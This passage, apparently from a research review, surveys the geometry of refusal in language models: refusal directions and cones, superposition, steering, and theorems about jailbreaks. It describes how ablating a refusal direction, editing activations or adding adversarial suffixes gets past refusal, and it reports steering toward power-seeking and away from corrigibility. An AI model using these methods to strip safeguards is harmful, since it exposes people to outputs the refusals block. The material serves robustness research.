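*Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested concepts closer to safety, though not refusal itself. It used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Phi-3.5-mini-Instruct, a small Microsoft model. Four of the eight concepts were tendencies that the model shows by choosing between two answers: power-seeking, wealth-seeking, self-awareness and corrigibility (willingness to accept human correction). The other four were tones of writing: humour, rudeness, excitement and sadness.

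To measure curvature, they trained a group of autoencoders to compress the activations for a concept to a few coordinates. They defined the length of a path through these coordinates by how much the reconstruction changes along it, adding length where the autoencoders disagree. They then divided the length of the shortest path between two activations by the straight-line distance between their compressed coordinates, for 500 random pairs per concept. They take ratios well above 1 as evidence that the activation space isn't flat.

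However, the path's length is measured in the reconstructed activations and the straight line's in the compressed coordinates, so the two lengths are in different units. If an autoencoder doubled all lengths when reconstructing, the ratio would be 2 even for perfectly flat data. The penalty for disagreement also raises the ratio where data are scarce. A ratio above 1 therefore doesn't establish a bend by itself, and differences in the ratio between concepts could partly come from how their autoencoders scale the data.

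Their steering method fits curved coordinates to the activations, using polynomials of degree 2 or 3, and moves along a straight line in those coordinates. They first tested it on artificial data, using patches of a sphere of adjustable radius in 512 dimensions. On nearly flat patches it did about as well as ordinary steering. On strongly curved patches it strayed about a third as far from the data as ordinary steering did.

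Results on the two language models were mixed:

| Concept | Phi, straight | Phi, curved | Llama, straight | Llama, curved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 2.9% | 14.9% | 16% | 47% |
| Wealth-seeking | 2.3% | 6.7% | 15% | 28% |
| Self-awareness | 0.6% | 25.4% | 14% | 24% |
| Corrigibility | 2.1% | 93.4% | 21% | 17% |
| Humour | 85 | 75 | 54.9 | 28.2 |
| Rudeness | 61 | 100 | 85.7 | 26.1 |
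| Excitement | 90 | 90 | 41.4 | 37.9 |
| Sadness | 85 | 100 | 15.4 | 19.5 |

The percentages are the largest increases in the probability of the matching answer, and the other figures are increases in a score out of 100 that another language model gave. Curved steering did better in ten of the sixteen comparisons and worse in five, with one tie. It can adjust the direction and size of the push for each activation, which could help even if the data don't lie on a curve.

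Raval and colleagues provide some evidence for that simpler explanation. They grouped the Llama activations for corrigibility into clusters and calculated a straight steering direction for each. These directions differed considerably from the overall direction and also fell into groups. This supports the idea that the direction depends on the input, which could result from either a curved set or separate clusters.

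### The single refusal direction

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) studied 13 open chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, with between 1.8 billion and 72 billion parameters. In each model, one direction separating the average activations for harmful and harmless instructions had a large effect on refusal. Removing it from the activations mostly stopped the models from refusing a set of 100 harmful instructions, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list the physical benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

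This shows that one direction is enough to control refusal, so anyone who can edit activations can use it as a universal attack. It doesn't show whether other directions would work too. It is also weak evidence about the shape of the encoding, because the difference between two averages is a single vector even if one or both groups lie on a curve.

### A cone of refusal directions

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, looked for directions by their effect on the model's answers instead of by comparing averages. A useful direction had to meet three conditions. Adding it had to produce refusals, removing it had to prevent them, and removing it had to leave answers to harmless prompts nearly unchanged. They then looked for a set of perpendicular directions $b_1,\dots,b_N$ for which every vector in

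$$\left\{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lambda_i b_i \;:\; \lambda_i\ge 0\right\}$$

apart from zero has these properties. This set is a cone with $N$ dimensions. The weights can't be negative because reversing a direction would weaken refusal instead of strengthening it.

Wollschläger and colleagues found such cones with up to five dimensions in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. They drew 256 random directions from each cone and measured how often the model answered harmful requests after they removed each one. As they added dimensions, the least effective directions became even less effective, and in the Qwen family this happened at fewer dimensions in smaller models. They suggest that larger activation spaces have room for more directions. The activation space of Qwen 2.5 has 1,536 dimensions in the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 5,120 in the 14-billion-parameter model.

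The directions in a five-dimensional cone seem unlikely to all be approximations of one true direction, because five perpendicular directions can't all lie close to the same one. If they are equally close to it, each has a cosine of $1/\sqrt{5}$, or about 0.45, with it. (The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones.) Removing one of the five would then erase only a fifth of a signal stored purely along the true direction, which probably wouldn't stop most refusals.

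Perpendicular directions can still affect the same mechanism. In Gemma 2 2B, Wollschläger and colleagues found a refusal direction perpendicular to the one computed from the difference of averages. Removing either direction weakened the other in later layers, because the network's nonlinear steps mix them. They therefore introduced a stricter condition, representational independence, which requires that removing one direction leave the other equally strong at every layer. They found several refusal directions that approximately meet this condition, though each new one was less effective. In Gemma 2 2B, removing several of these together weakened refusal more than removing one, which suggests that they belong to partly separate mechanisms.

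An attacker can influence at least one of these directions through the prompt alone. Wollschläger and colleagues found strings of text that greatly weakened that direction, and the model then answered 36% of the harmful requests. The best direction may also depend on the input. When they chose the most effective of a few directions from the cone for each prompt, they got more harmful answers than from the same number of random attempts with one direction. The advantage disappeared as the number of attempts grew.

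The cone describes which edits to the activations work, not where natural activations lie, and the space it spans is flat. These experiments support several directions and a cone, and weakly support an input-dependent direction, but they don't test for a curved set. Wollschläger and colleagues list as a limitation that all the searches used the same target answers, which may have kept the directions from capturing fully distinct mechanisms.

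### Bends that come from the plot

In *Refusal Behavior in Large Language Models*, Hildebrandt, Maier and colleagues (2025) claim that refusal is nonlinear. They ran harmful and harmless instructions through six small models, two each from the Llama 3.2, Qwen2 and Bloom families, and used three methods to reduce the activations at each layer to a few dimensions. Principal component analysis (PCA) is linear and keeps only the first few principal components. The other two, t-SNE and UMAP, are nonlinear and designed mainly to keep neighbouring points together.

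They scored how well each method separated the two groups of prompts. After rescaling every dimension, the score is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{D}}\left[\frac{\bar d_1+\bar d_2}{2}-\bar d_{12}\right],$$

where $D$ is the number of dimensions, $\bar d_1$ and $\bar d_2$ are the average distances within the two groups, and $\bar d_{12}$ is the average distance between them. It is 0 for groups that overlap completely and close to −1 for compact, well-separated ones. At the best layer for each model, PCA scored between −0.40 and −0.51, t-SNE between −0.60 and −0.73, and UMAP between −0.65 and −0.89. Hildebrandt and colleagues conclude from these scores and from the shapes of the clusters that refusal is nonlinear and has several dimensions.

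The conclusion doesn't follow, because they calculated the scores after the reduction. Imagine two wide, flat sheets of points, one just above the other. A flat plane separates them perfectly. PCA keeps the two directions in which the sheets are wide and discards the one that separates them, so the groups overlap in its plot. UMAP and t-SNE keep neighbours together and may show two distinct islands. The nonlinear methods would score better even though the boundary is flat. A fairer test would compare a linear and a nonlinear classifier on the full activations, using new prompts. (Nonlinear probes that predict whether a jailbreak will succeed are a separate line of evidence.)

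Apparent bends need the same caution. t-SNE and UMAP can bend a straight line or break it into pieces. PCA can't, but it can make other shapes look like an arch. Suppose each new value of a feature moves the activation one step in a new direction, perpendicular to all the earlier steps, so that the points form a staircase through many dimensions. If there are many steps, the first two principal components capture about 61% and 15% of the variance, and the plot shows a smooth arch. An arch in a two-dimensional plot may therefore mean only that neighbouring values have similar activations and distant values don't.

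The clusters also may not represent refusal. Hildebrandt and colleagues took the harmless prompts from a general instruction data set and the harmful ones from a collection made for attacks, so the two groups also differ in wording and topic. In the smallest Qwen2 model, PCA separated them best at the first layer, which is early for a decision about refusing. Some plots also split the harmful prompts into smaller clusters. Hildebrandt and colleagues suggest that these may be more specific types of harm, which would support several directions but wouldn't require a curve.

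### Eleven reasons to refuse

Chat models refuse some requests for reasons other than harm. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) compared 11 categories of refusal, including hate speech, help with crimes, unqualified professional advice, incomplete questions and tasks the model can't perform. They used the chat versions of Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B. For each category, they calculated the direction from the average activation for 32 benign prompts to the average for 32 prompts that call for a refusal.

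In Gemma, the cosine between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were nearly perpendicular. The safety categories resembled each other more than they resembled the categories for unclear or impossible requests. Joad and colleagues conclude that different kinds of refusal have distinct directions.

The typical cosines are hard to interpret because ten of the eleven directions start from the same pool of benign prompts. If the benign average and the ten category averages were all equally far apart, with no two categories especially close, any two categories would form an equilateral triangle with the benign average. Their directions would then meet at 60 degrees, a cosine of 0.5. Cosines near 0.5 are therefore weak evidence for either a shared refusal feature or a special arrangement of the categories. Departures from 0.5, such as the grouping of the safety categories,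 are more informative.

Joad and colleagues then added each direction to the activations and tested the models on 200 prompts. Half of the prompts called for a refusal and half were benign, and the prompts were chosen so that each unaltered model refused 50% of each kind. In Gemma, every direction raised the refusal rate to 92–100% on prompts that called for a refusal and 93–100% on benign prompts. Most directions had similar effects in Llama and Qwen, but the one for incomplete questions was weaker in Llama and had almost no effect in Qwen.

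These figures partly reflect a ceiling, because all directions look alike when a model refuses nearly everything. Joad and colleagues also tried weaker pushes and report that the categories still followed the same trade-off, though some rose more gradually. The directions differed in the wording of the refusals they produced. With the direction for questions that treat the model as a person, the model stressed that it isn't human, while the direction for incomplete questions led to short expressions of confusion.

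Removing directions gave a less uniform result. On harmful prompts that the models normally refused, removing one category's direction reversed at most 14.1% of refusals in Gemma, 39.1% in Llama and 73.5% in Qwen, and often far fewer. Removing a direction calculated from a mixture of all 11 categories reversed 81.1% in Gemma, 69.5% in Llama and 87.1% in Qwen.

Flat geometry can explain why adding a direction and removing it have different effects. If ten directions all have cosines of 0.5 with one another, each has a cosine of 0.74 with their average. Adding any of them therefore pushes the model strongly along the average direction. Removing one erases only about 55% of a signal that lies along the average, while removing the average direction erases all of it.

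Joad and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders to look for what the directions share. They found a small set of dictionary entries that are active across all the categories, and many others that are each specific to a single topic or style of refusal. These results suggest that there are several directions with a shared core. The categories have no natural order, so the experiment couldn't have revealed a curve running through them.

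### Recognising harm and refusing

A model could recognise that a request is harmful and still answer it. In *Knowing without Acting*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026) tried to separate recognising harm from refusing in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. They looked for a recognition axis, which distinguishes harmful from harmless content, and an execution axis, which carries the decision to refuse. In early layers the two axes pointed in nearly opposite directions, with a cosine of about −0.9. In deep layers the cosine approached the range expected of random vectors. Wu and colleagues interpret this to mean that recognition and refusal are linked like a reflex in early layers and become independent processes in deep ones.

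The strongly negative values may come partly from how they define the axes. Let $H$ be the average difference between harmful and harmless prompts when the parts of the network most responsible for refusal are switched off, and let $D$ be the same difference in the normal model. By their own derivation, the axes are approximately

$$v_{\text{recognise}}\propto H,\qquad v_{\text{refuse}}\propto D-H.$$

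The recognition difference therefore enters the refusal axis with a minus sign. The cosine is negative whenever the scalar projection of $D$ onto $H$ is less than the length of $H$, whether or not the model has anything like a reflex.

A cosine near zero between two directions doesn't prove they are independent, since random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular anyway. Wollschläger and colleagues showed that even perpendicular directions can affect each other in later layers.

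Experiments on the models' behaviour test the separation more directly. Wu and colleagues wrote 100 prompts that have both an innocent and a harmful reading, then pushed the activations along the recognition axis:

| Model | Harmful reading, before | Harmful reading, after | Share of the harmful readings that ended in refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4% | 42% | 9.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 27% | 74% | 93.2% |
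| Qwen2.5-7B | 8% | 96% | 93.8% |

Only Llama clearly fits the idea of recognising harm without refusing, since it usually continued with darker content and a warning. In Mistral and Qwen, the harmful reading nearly always led to a refusal, so recognising harm and refusing remain closely linked in these models, even if the two axes are almost perpendicular in deep layers.

The execution axis also worked better in Llama. Adding it to 100 harmless instructions raised refusals from none to 96 in Llama, but only to 42 in Mistral and 18 in Qwen. Wu and colleagues suggest that Qwen controls refusal through a larger subspace. That could mean several directions or a curved set, and they note that linear methods like theirs would not be enough to map any nonlinear structure.

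Harmfulness and refusal are each encoded along a straight line at any given layer. The angle between the two lines changes with depth, but each layer has its own activation space, so a direction that turns from layer to layer isn't curved in the way the weekday circle is. The results support separate linear features for harmfulness and refusal.

### Grading the harm

The experiments on refusal all compare groups of prompts, whereas the experiments that found curves used ordered values. Researchers could order harmfulness too, by writing requests on a single topic that range from harmless through borderline to severe. They could then check whether the average activation for the middle group lies on the line between the averages for the other two. Harmfulness is more likely to be encoded along a curve than refusal, which may have only two states with little in between.

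Sampling error alone would produce an apparent bend in such a test. In a high-dimensional space, the error in an average is almost entirely perpendicular to any given line. With 32 prompts per group, as in the experiments of Joad and colleagues, three groups whose true centres are evenly spaced along a straight line would still appear bent. The middle average would typically miss the midpoint of the other two by about 0.22 times the typical distance of a single prompt from its group's centre. Splitting the prompts into two halves would help, because a real bend should point the same way in both. Keeping the topic constant would also help, since a middle group mostly about fraud, between groups about cooking and weapons, would lie off the line for reasons unrelated to harm.

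## Do attacks need curvature, and what does it change when present?

Attacks don't need curvature. A network with only straight-line features and flat decision boundaries can still be easy to fool, because it may store more features than it has dimensions, which makes their directions overlap. Curvature can make a single input easier to attack by bringing the boundary closer to it, but it can also make it harder for one change to work on many inputs.

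### More features than dimensions

A space with 20 dimensions has room for only 20 mutually perpendicular directions. A network can still store 100 features in it by letting their directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. This works when each input contains only a few of the features, which limits how much they interfere with each other. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) demonstrated superposition in small networks that compress and reconstruct a list of features, and suggested a link to adversarial examples.

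Suppose feature $i$ has the value $a_i$ and a direction $v_i$ of length 1, so that the activation is $h=\sum_i a_i v_i$. To read feature $j$, the next layer projects $h$ onto $v_j$:

$$v_j\cdot h \;=\; a_j+\sum_{i\neq j}a_i\,(v_j\cdot v_i).$$

The sum on the right is the interference. On ordinary inputs only a few of its terms are nonzero, and the network can remove small errors with a negative bias and a ReLU, which together set every reading below a threshold to zero. But an attacker can change all the features slightly, choosing the sign of each change so that all the terms have the same sign.

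The best change of total length $\rho$ alters each feature in proportion to its overlap with $v_j$. It moves the reading by

$$\rho\,\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i (v_j\cdot v_i)^2},$$

where the sum now includes $j$ itself. Without superposition the square root is 1. If 100 directions spread evenly over 20 dimensions, the squared overlaps add up to 100/20 = 5, so the reading moves 2.2 times as far. With $\rho=1$, the attacker changes each of the other 99 features by only about 0.09, yet those changes contribute 1.8 of the 2.2.

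This calculation involves no curvature. It resembles Goodfellow's older explanation, in which the small effects of many pixels add up, but here the overlaps between features determine which small effects the attacker can use.

Elhage and colleagues tested attacks that changed the input by up to a tenth of the average input's length. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension. More training data wouldn't necessarily help, because superposition can remain the best solution for sparse features even with unlimited data. Adversarial training reduced superposition, but eliminated it only when the attacks were 80% as long as the input. Elhage and colleagues were hesitant to say how much of this applies to networks in practical use.

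### Predicting the attack from the overlaps

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, predicted what such attacks should look like and compared the prediction with attacks that an algorithm found. Each input has one group of numbers per class, and the correct class is the one whose group has the largest sum. A linear network compresses the input to $m$ dimensions and then computes a score for each of $k$ classes, with $m$ smaller than $k$. Because the correct class depends only on these sums, they could recompute it after every attack. They counted only attacks that changed the network's answer without changing the correct class.

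Let $W_e$ be the matrix that compresses the input $x$, and let $w_c$ be the direction along which the network reads the score of class $c$. The lead of a target class $t$ over the source class $s$ is $(w_t-w_s)\cdot W_e x$. Adding $\delta$ to the input changes this lead by $\delta\cdot g$, where

$$g=W_e^{\top}(w_t-w_s).$$

The best $\delta$ of a fixed length therefore points along $g$. In the trained networks, $W_e$ stored the evidence for each class roughly along that class's own reading direction, so the attack should change the inputs of any class $c$ in proportion to $w_c\cdot(w_t-w_s)$.

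An example from the paper shows how this involves unrelated classes. In a plane, suppose class 1 has direction $(1,0)$ and class 2 has direction $(0,1)$. If class 3 lies halfway between them, at $(1,1)/\sqrt2$, an attack from class 1 to class 2 doesn't change the evidence for class 3. If class 3 lies at $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$, the same attack lowers the evidence for class 3 by 1.41 times as much as the evidence for class 1. Both arrangements fit three classes into two dimensions, so the amount of compression alone doesn't determine the attack.

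The attacks that the algorithm found had a cosine of 0.97 with the prediction for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in 10, and 0.92 for 90 in 30. Random directions had a cosine of about zero. The close match is partly expected, because the algorithm follows the slope of the loss, and in a linear network each score has the same slope at every input. However, a method that never estimates slopes still reached 0.55 in the largest network. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) also point out in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, that the formula alone doesn't identify superposition as the cause, because it describes the best attack on perpendicular features just as well.

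The control experiments are better evidence of a cause. With as many dimensions as classes, the network learned perpendicular directions, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded, because any change that altered the network's answer also altered the correct one. At the same attack strength, accuracy was 87.2% with 10 classes in 5 dimensions and 11.1% with 8 classes in 2 dimensions. When Stevinson and colleagues forced one class to stay perpendicular to all the others, attacks between the other classes left that class's inputs unchanged.

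They also tested whether overlaps explain transfer. Rotating a whole arrangement of directions leaves every overlap the same, so two networks whose arrangements differ only by a rotation have the same best attack. To make independently trained networks more or less alike, Stevinson and colleagues varied which classes tended to be active together in the training data:

| Classes active together | Similarity of overlaps between networks (6 classes, 2 dimensions) | Attacks that transferred |
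|---|---|---|
| None | 0.18 | 5% |
| Fixed pairs | 0.47 | 33% |
| Neighbours around a cycle | 0.92 | 98% |

Networks that shared an arrangement therefore shared their weaknesses, even though every feature was straight. Shared arrangements may explain less about very accurate networks. Image classifiers trained only on CIFAR-10 tended to arrange their classes the same way each time, with the classes they confuse close together. But a classifier pretrained on millions of other images reached nearly 100% accuracy, and the order of its classes became random.

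Stevinson and colleagues placed a narrow layer just before the class scores in image classifiers. When this layer had only two dimensions for the ten CIFAR-10 classes, the overlaps between class directions predicted how an attack would affect the scores of the remaining classes, with a correlation of 0.89. For example, an attack that changed the classification from "truck" to "car" also raised the score for "ship" and lowered the one for "horse". When the layer had ten dimensions, the correlation fell to 0.16.

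However, the wider layer hardly made the classifier more robust. The average overlap between class directions fell from 0.61 to 0.12, but accuracy under attack rose only from 11.5% to 13.8%. Accuracy on ordinary images rose from 57.6% to 89.1%, so the wider network lost a larger share of its correct answers under attack. Stevinson and colleagues use the low, nearly unchanged accuracy under attack to argue that vulnerability isn't just a lack of capacity. The results also suggest that most of these classifiers' vulnerability came from something other than overlap between the final class directions, perhaps from features in earlier layers. Stevinson and colleagues accordingly claim that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, but they don't claim that it is necessary.

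### Changing superposition, and changing robustness

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, go further and treat superposition as a possible main cause of adversarial examples. They trained 30 of the toy networks from Elhage and colleagues (2022), each with 100 features and 20 dimensions, on data of varying sparsity. Sparser data led to more superposition, and networks with more superposition were more vulnerable. With attacks like those in the 2022 paper, the correlation between features per dimension and vulnerability was about 0.99.

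They then tested the reverse and found that robustness also affects superposition in toy networks. Adversarial training reduced the number of features per dimension, and in one pair of networks they examined closely, the ordinary network had about twice as much interference as the robust one.

The number of features only partly explained vulnerability. Vulnerability dipped when the networks arranged their features in pairs pointing in opposite directions, and adversarially trained networks were often more robust than expected from their level of superposition. Gorton and Lewis suspect that some arrangements are easier to attack than others, which fits the example with three classes in a plane.

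Gorton and Lewis could not set the level of superposition in a full-sized network, so they compared versions of the image classifier ResNet18 with different amounts of adversarial training. Sparse autoencoders reconstructed the activations of the more robust versions more accurately, which they interpret as a sign of less superposition. Attacks also activated more of the autoencoder's features. In the last stage, a strong attack raised the average number of active features from 126 to 351.

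Shi and colleagues consider this evidence indirect, because other differences between the networks could also affect how well an autoencoder reconstructs them. They cite Bereska and colleagues, who counted features differently and found that the number can increase as a network becomes more robust. They conclude that controlled examples link overlapping features to vulnerability, but that nobody has established how common or how necessary this mechanism is in deep networks.

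Language models have overlapping directions. Llama 3 8B has a vocabulary of more than 128,000 tokens, but its activations have only 4,096 dimensions, so its output directions can't all be perpendicular. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) reports that changing one feature in a language model can alter the influence of others that point in similar directions. Neither observation shows that jailbreaks exploit the overlap.

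### An illustration: bending a line

The next two examples illustrate what curvature would add if straight features are already vulnerable. They use convenient numbers and don't describe any measured model.

Suppose a model encodes how harmful a request is along a straight line, and a flat decision boundary crosses that line at a right angle. If a refused request sits 1.05 units from the boundary, an attacker who can edit activations needs to push it 1.05 units along the line to end the refusal.

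If we bend the line into an arc of a circle with radius 1, without stretching it, and place the request at the top of the circle, refusal still ends 1.05 units along the arc, now 60 degrees around. The straight path to that point is 1.00 long, so the bend already shortens the attacker's path slightly. However, the attacker can cross the boundary at any point, and the arc doesn't determine where the boundary lies off the arc.

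If the boundary is a ray from the centre of the circle through the exit point, its nearest point is $\sin 60°$, or 0.87, away. If it is the horizontal chord through the exit point, the attacker can reach it by moving straight down $1-\cos 60°$, or 0.50. The model behaves the same at every point of the arc in both cases, so tests on natural inputs couldn't distinguish the two boundaries.

A gentler bend doesn't always help the defender. The next table keeps the exit 1.05 units along the arc and changes only the radius:

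| Radius of the arc | Distance along the arc | Distance if the boundary is a ray from the centre | Distance if the boundary is a horizontal chord |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.05 | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1.05 | 1.00 | 0.27 |
| 10 | 1.05 | 1.05 | 0.05 |

As the arc straightens, the shortcut disappears with the ray, but with the chord it gets shorter, because the boundary then runs almost parallel to the arc, much as it does in the dimpled manifold model. A straight line crossing the boundary at the same angles as the three arcs would give distances of 0.91, 0.52 and 0.11, so the bend roughly halves the distance and the angle accounts for the rest of the reduction.

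This weakens the simplest version of the first hypothesis, which predicts that the smallest successful change shrinks as encodings become more curved. The prediction holds for the ray but not for the chord. The shortcut also ends inside the circle, where no natural activation lies, so the push might produce only nonsense.

### An illustration: harm on opposite sides of a circle

The bent line concerned only tailored attacks, which an attacker adapts to one input. A second example compares them with shared, or universal, attacks.

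In a simple example, two kinds of harmful request lie on a circle of radius 1 at 0 and 180 degrees, and two kinds of harmless request lie at 90 and 270 degrees. The decision boundary is the two diagonals through the centre, so the model refuses requests in the left and right quarters and answers those in the top and bottom quarters.

Each harmful point is $1/\sqrt2$, or about 0.71, from the nearest diagonal. The shift $(-0.5,\,0.5)$ moves the point on the right from $(1,0)$ to the boundary at $(0.5,\,0.5)$. The same shift moves the point on the left from $(-1,0)$ to $(-1.5,\,0.5)$, where the model still refuses.

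For one shift $(a,b)$ to work on both points, it must satisfy $|b|\ge|1+a|$ and $|b|\ge|1-a|$. Together these mean $|b|\ge 1+|a|$, so the shortest shift that works moves both points straight up or down by 1, which is 41% farther than a tailored attack. If both points were instead 0.71 from a single flat boundary, one shift of 0.71 would be enough.

The attacker would also have more trouble finding the shift. The two harmful points average to the centre of the circle, and so do the harmless ones. The difference between the averages, which Arditi and colleagues used to find their refusal direction, is therefore zero.

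Adding more alternating groups increases the size of the shared shift relative to a tailored one, but it also brings each point closer to the boundary. With three harmful and three harmless points spaced evenly around the circle, and boundaries halfway between neighbours, a tailored attack needs a shift of 0.50 and a shared attack still needs a shift of 1, so the ratio is higher only because the tailored shift is smaller.

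The figure of 1 applies only to attacks that add the same vector to every activation. An attacker who knows the layout could instead rotate every activation by 45 degrees, which brings both harmful points to the boundary. Removing the horizontal part of every activation also brings both points to the boundary, at the centre where all four regions meet. Each operation is a single rule, but it moves different points in different directions. A curved layout is therefore a weaker defence against someone who can both study and edit activations.

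The result does not contradict the theorem of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues that curvature allows smaller shared attacks, because that theorem requires the boundary to bend towards most inputs along the same directions. Jetley and colleagues illustrate the idea with an arc just outside the boundary. A change long enough to cross the arc must also cross the boundary, and if the same direction works for many inputs, the change is universal. Curvature allows a small shared change when inputs have such a direction in common, but requires a large one when their nearest boundary points lie in different directions.

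Universal attacks on flat boundaries are limited because they must add a vector to some points and subtract it from others. This limit matters little for jailbreaks, because the attacker only wants to move requests from refusal to an answer.

### When training prefers the flat rule

A proof about training gives a case where a many-sided boundary protects against both kinds of attack. *Feature Averaging* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) studies data in $d$ dimensions that form $k$ clusters. The cluster centres are mutually perpendicular and have length $\sqrt d$, and the two classes contain similar numbers of clusters.

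Li and colleagues prove that gradient descent from small starting weights leaves every neuron in a two-layer ReLU network with nearly the average of the cluster centres of one class. The network then compares two averages, so its boundary is almost flat around the data. A single shift of about $\sqrt{d/k}$ against the averaged direction moves a whole class across the boundary. The network could instead dedicate a neuron to each cluster, and recognising the clusters separately would let it withstand changes of the order of $\sqrt d$.

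An example with ten clusters, five in each class, shows the difference if we ignore the random scatter around their centres. A tailored or shared attack of length $0.32\sqrt d$ defeats the averaged rule. A rule that picks the nearest cluster centre has a boundary with many flat sides, and a tailored attack on it needs length $0.71\sqrt d$. The shortest shared attack, a single shift that moves all five clusters of a class across that boundary, has length $0.91\sqrt d$.

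The features are straight under both rules, and only the boundary differs. The more complicated boundary is safer here because the network uses each feature at full strength instead of weakening them all by averaging. Li and colleagues prove that a network learns the robust solution if the training labels identify the cluster as well as the class. In their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, finer labels also made networks more robust. The equivalent for a language model might be learning to recognise different kinds of harm separately, although they didn't test that.

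### Activations that no prompt produces

An attacker who can edit activations can take the shortcut across the arc, but one who controls only the prompt may not be able to. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) ask in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* whether a prompt can ever reproduce the effect of adding a vector to the activations.

A model with a limited context length accepts a finite number of prompts, so at any layer they produce a finite number of points in a continuous space. Mishra and colleagues prove that adding a random vector to one of these points has zero probability of landing exactly on another. The same is true of vectors computed as the difference between two averages, the usual way to find a refusal direction. If someone chooses a vector to hit another prompt's activation at one token, the two sequences almost surely separate at the next token. These probabilities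 are over the random weights at the start of training, and the proof assumes smooth activation functions.

The theorem covers only exact matches, which limits its relevance to security. Even a push of one millionth would lead to a point that no prompt reaches exactly, though it would hardly change the model's behaviour. A jailbreak only needs to cross the boundary, and the region beyond it contains infinitely many points. Mishra and colleagues leave near-matches to future work, and their theorem doesn't cover the rounding of numbers in real computers.

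Their experiments are more informative about near-matches. In three small open models, they removed the refusal direction from the activations as each model processed harmful requests, then searched token by token for a prompt that would produce the altered activations. The same search recovered the original prompts from unaltered activations, but it failed at the first token on the altered ones. When they instead took the nearest available token at each position, they mostly recovered the original request, which the model refused. The altered activations had therefore moved away from those of the original prompt without coming close to those of another prompt of the same length.

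They also tried longer prompts that began with examples of a model complying with harmful requests. With 32 or 64 examples, Llama-3.2-1B often complied too, but its activations were farther from the altered ones than without any examples, so the prompt and the edit got past refusal in different ways.

A model can resist a text-based attack and still be vulnerable to removal of its refusal direction. Mishra and colleagues compared a simple text-based attack with removing the refusal direction, and counted a reply as a success if it contained no standard refusal phrase. On ordinary Llama 3 8B, the text attack succeeded 92.8% of the time and removing the direction succeeded 99.0% of the time. On a version trained to withstand disturbances of its activations, the text attack never succeeded, but removing the direction still succeeded 91.0% of the time.

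Prompts can still produce unusual activations. *From Stories to Features* (2026) examined nonsense suffixes, found by an algorithm, that cause jailbreaks. In several models, these suffixes shifted safety-related features, such as those for harmful content and the disclosure of secrets, before the model began its reply. Wollschläger and colleagues likewise found strings that weakened a refusal direction. Stevinson and colleagues expect attacks on overlapping features to lie off the natural manifold, because natural data don't activate features in the necessary combinations. Gibberish isn't natural data either, so an attacker who can only write prompts can leave the set of natural activations but can't reach every point outside it.

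An attacker who edits activations may want the shortest push, but one who rewrites a prompt can move the activation a long way with no extra effort. In the example of the bent line, whether the boundary is 0.50 or 1.05 away matters less to the second attacker than whether some prompt that still makes the harmful request produces an activation on the other side.

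## Do the geometric theorems carry over to jailbreaks of language models?

The geometric theorems carry over only partly. The theorems about images concern small changes to the input, and rewriting a prompt isn't a small change in any obvious sense. Theorists have therefore measured the size of the attacker's change in other ways, for example in the probabilities of the model's replies or in the vectors that represent its input. Their results hold in those spaces, but they don't show that anyone could type a prompt that jailbreaks the model. The results also don't require any curvature.

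### A theorem that calls jailbreaks unavoidable

In *Mission Impossible*, Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024) split each prompt into a concept (what the request is about) and a query (how the user asks). The attacker may change the query but not the concept. Suppose the model has $n$ possible replies for a given concept, each a whole passage of text, and $h$ of them are harmful. The model gives each reply a probability. These $n$ probabilities add up to 1, so they define a point in a flat set called a simplex. With three possible replies, the simplex is a triangle, and a model that always gives the same reply is at a corner.

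The harmful zone consists of all points where harmful replies have a total probability of at least $p$, and the safe zone is the rest. A prompt counts as a jailbreak if it puts the model in the harmful zone. An attacker who gets there needs at most about $1/p$ attempts to obtain a harmful reply, so Su and colleagues argue that $p$ should be very small.

They treat the aligned model as a random draw from the models that alignment training might produce, and they assume that rewording the query can move the model's point by up to $\epsilon$. The rest of the proof resembles the one for the sphere by Shafahi and colleagues. It expands the harmful zone by $\epsilon$ and calculates how little of the simplex remains outside. The attacker succeeds, with either the direct request or a reworded one, with probability at least

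$$1-\gamma\left(1-\Phi\!\left(a+\epsilon\sqrt{n-1}\right)\right),\qquad a\approx\frac{h-1-(n-1)p}{\sqrt{(n-1)\,p\,(1-p)}}.$$

Here $\Phi(x)$ is the area under the standard normal curve to the left of $x$, and $\Phi(a)$ is roughly the share of the simplex that the harmful zone occupies. The factor $\gamma$, which corresponds to $V_c$ in the sphere theorem, is the aligned models' peak density relative to a uniform distribution, counting only points too safe for the attacker to move into the harmful zone.

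With $n-1=10{,}000$, $p=0.1$ and 901 harmful replies, $a=-100/30=-3.33$ and the harmful zone occupies about 0.04% of the simplex. If $\epsilon=0.05$, the second term adds $0.05\times100=5$, which gives $\Phi(1.67)\approx0.95$. When $\gamma=1$, the attacker therefore succeeds against at least 95% of the models that training might produce. The bound guarantees nothing once $\gamma$ exceeds about 21.

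The last step of the proof replaces a longer expression with a simpler and weaker one. With the longer expression, the value in this example is 5.7 instead of 1.67, and $\gamma$ could reach roughly 100 million before the bound became vacuous.

### A model that usually refuses

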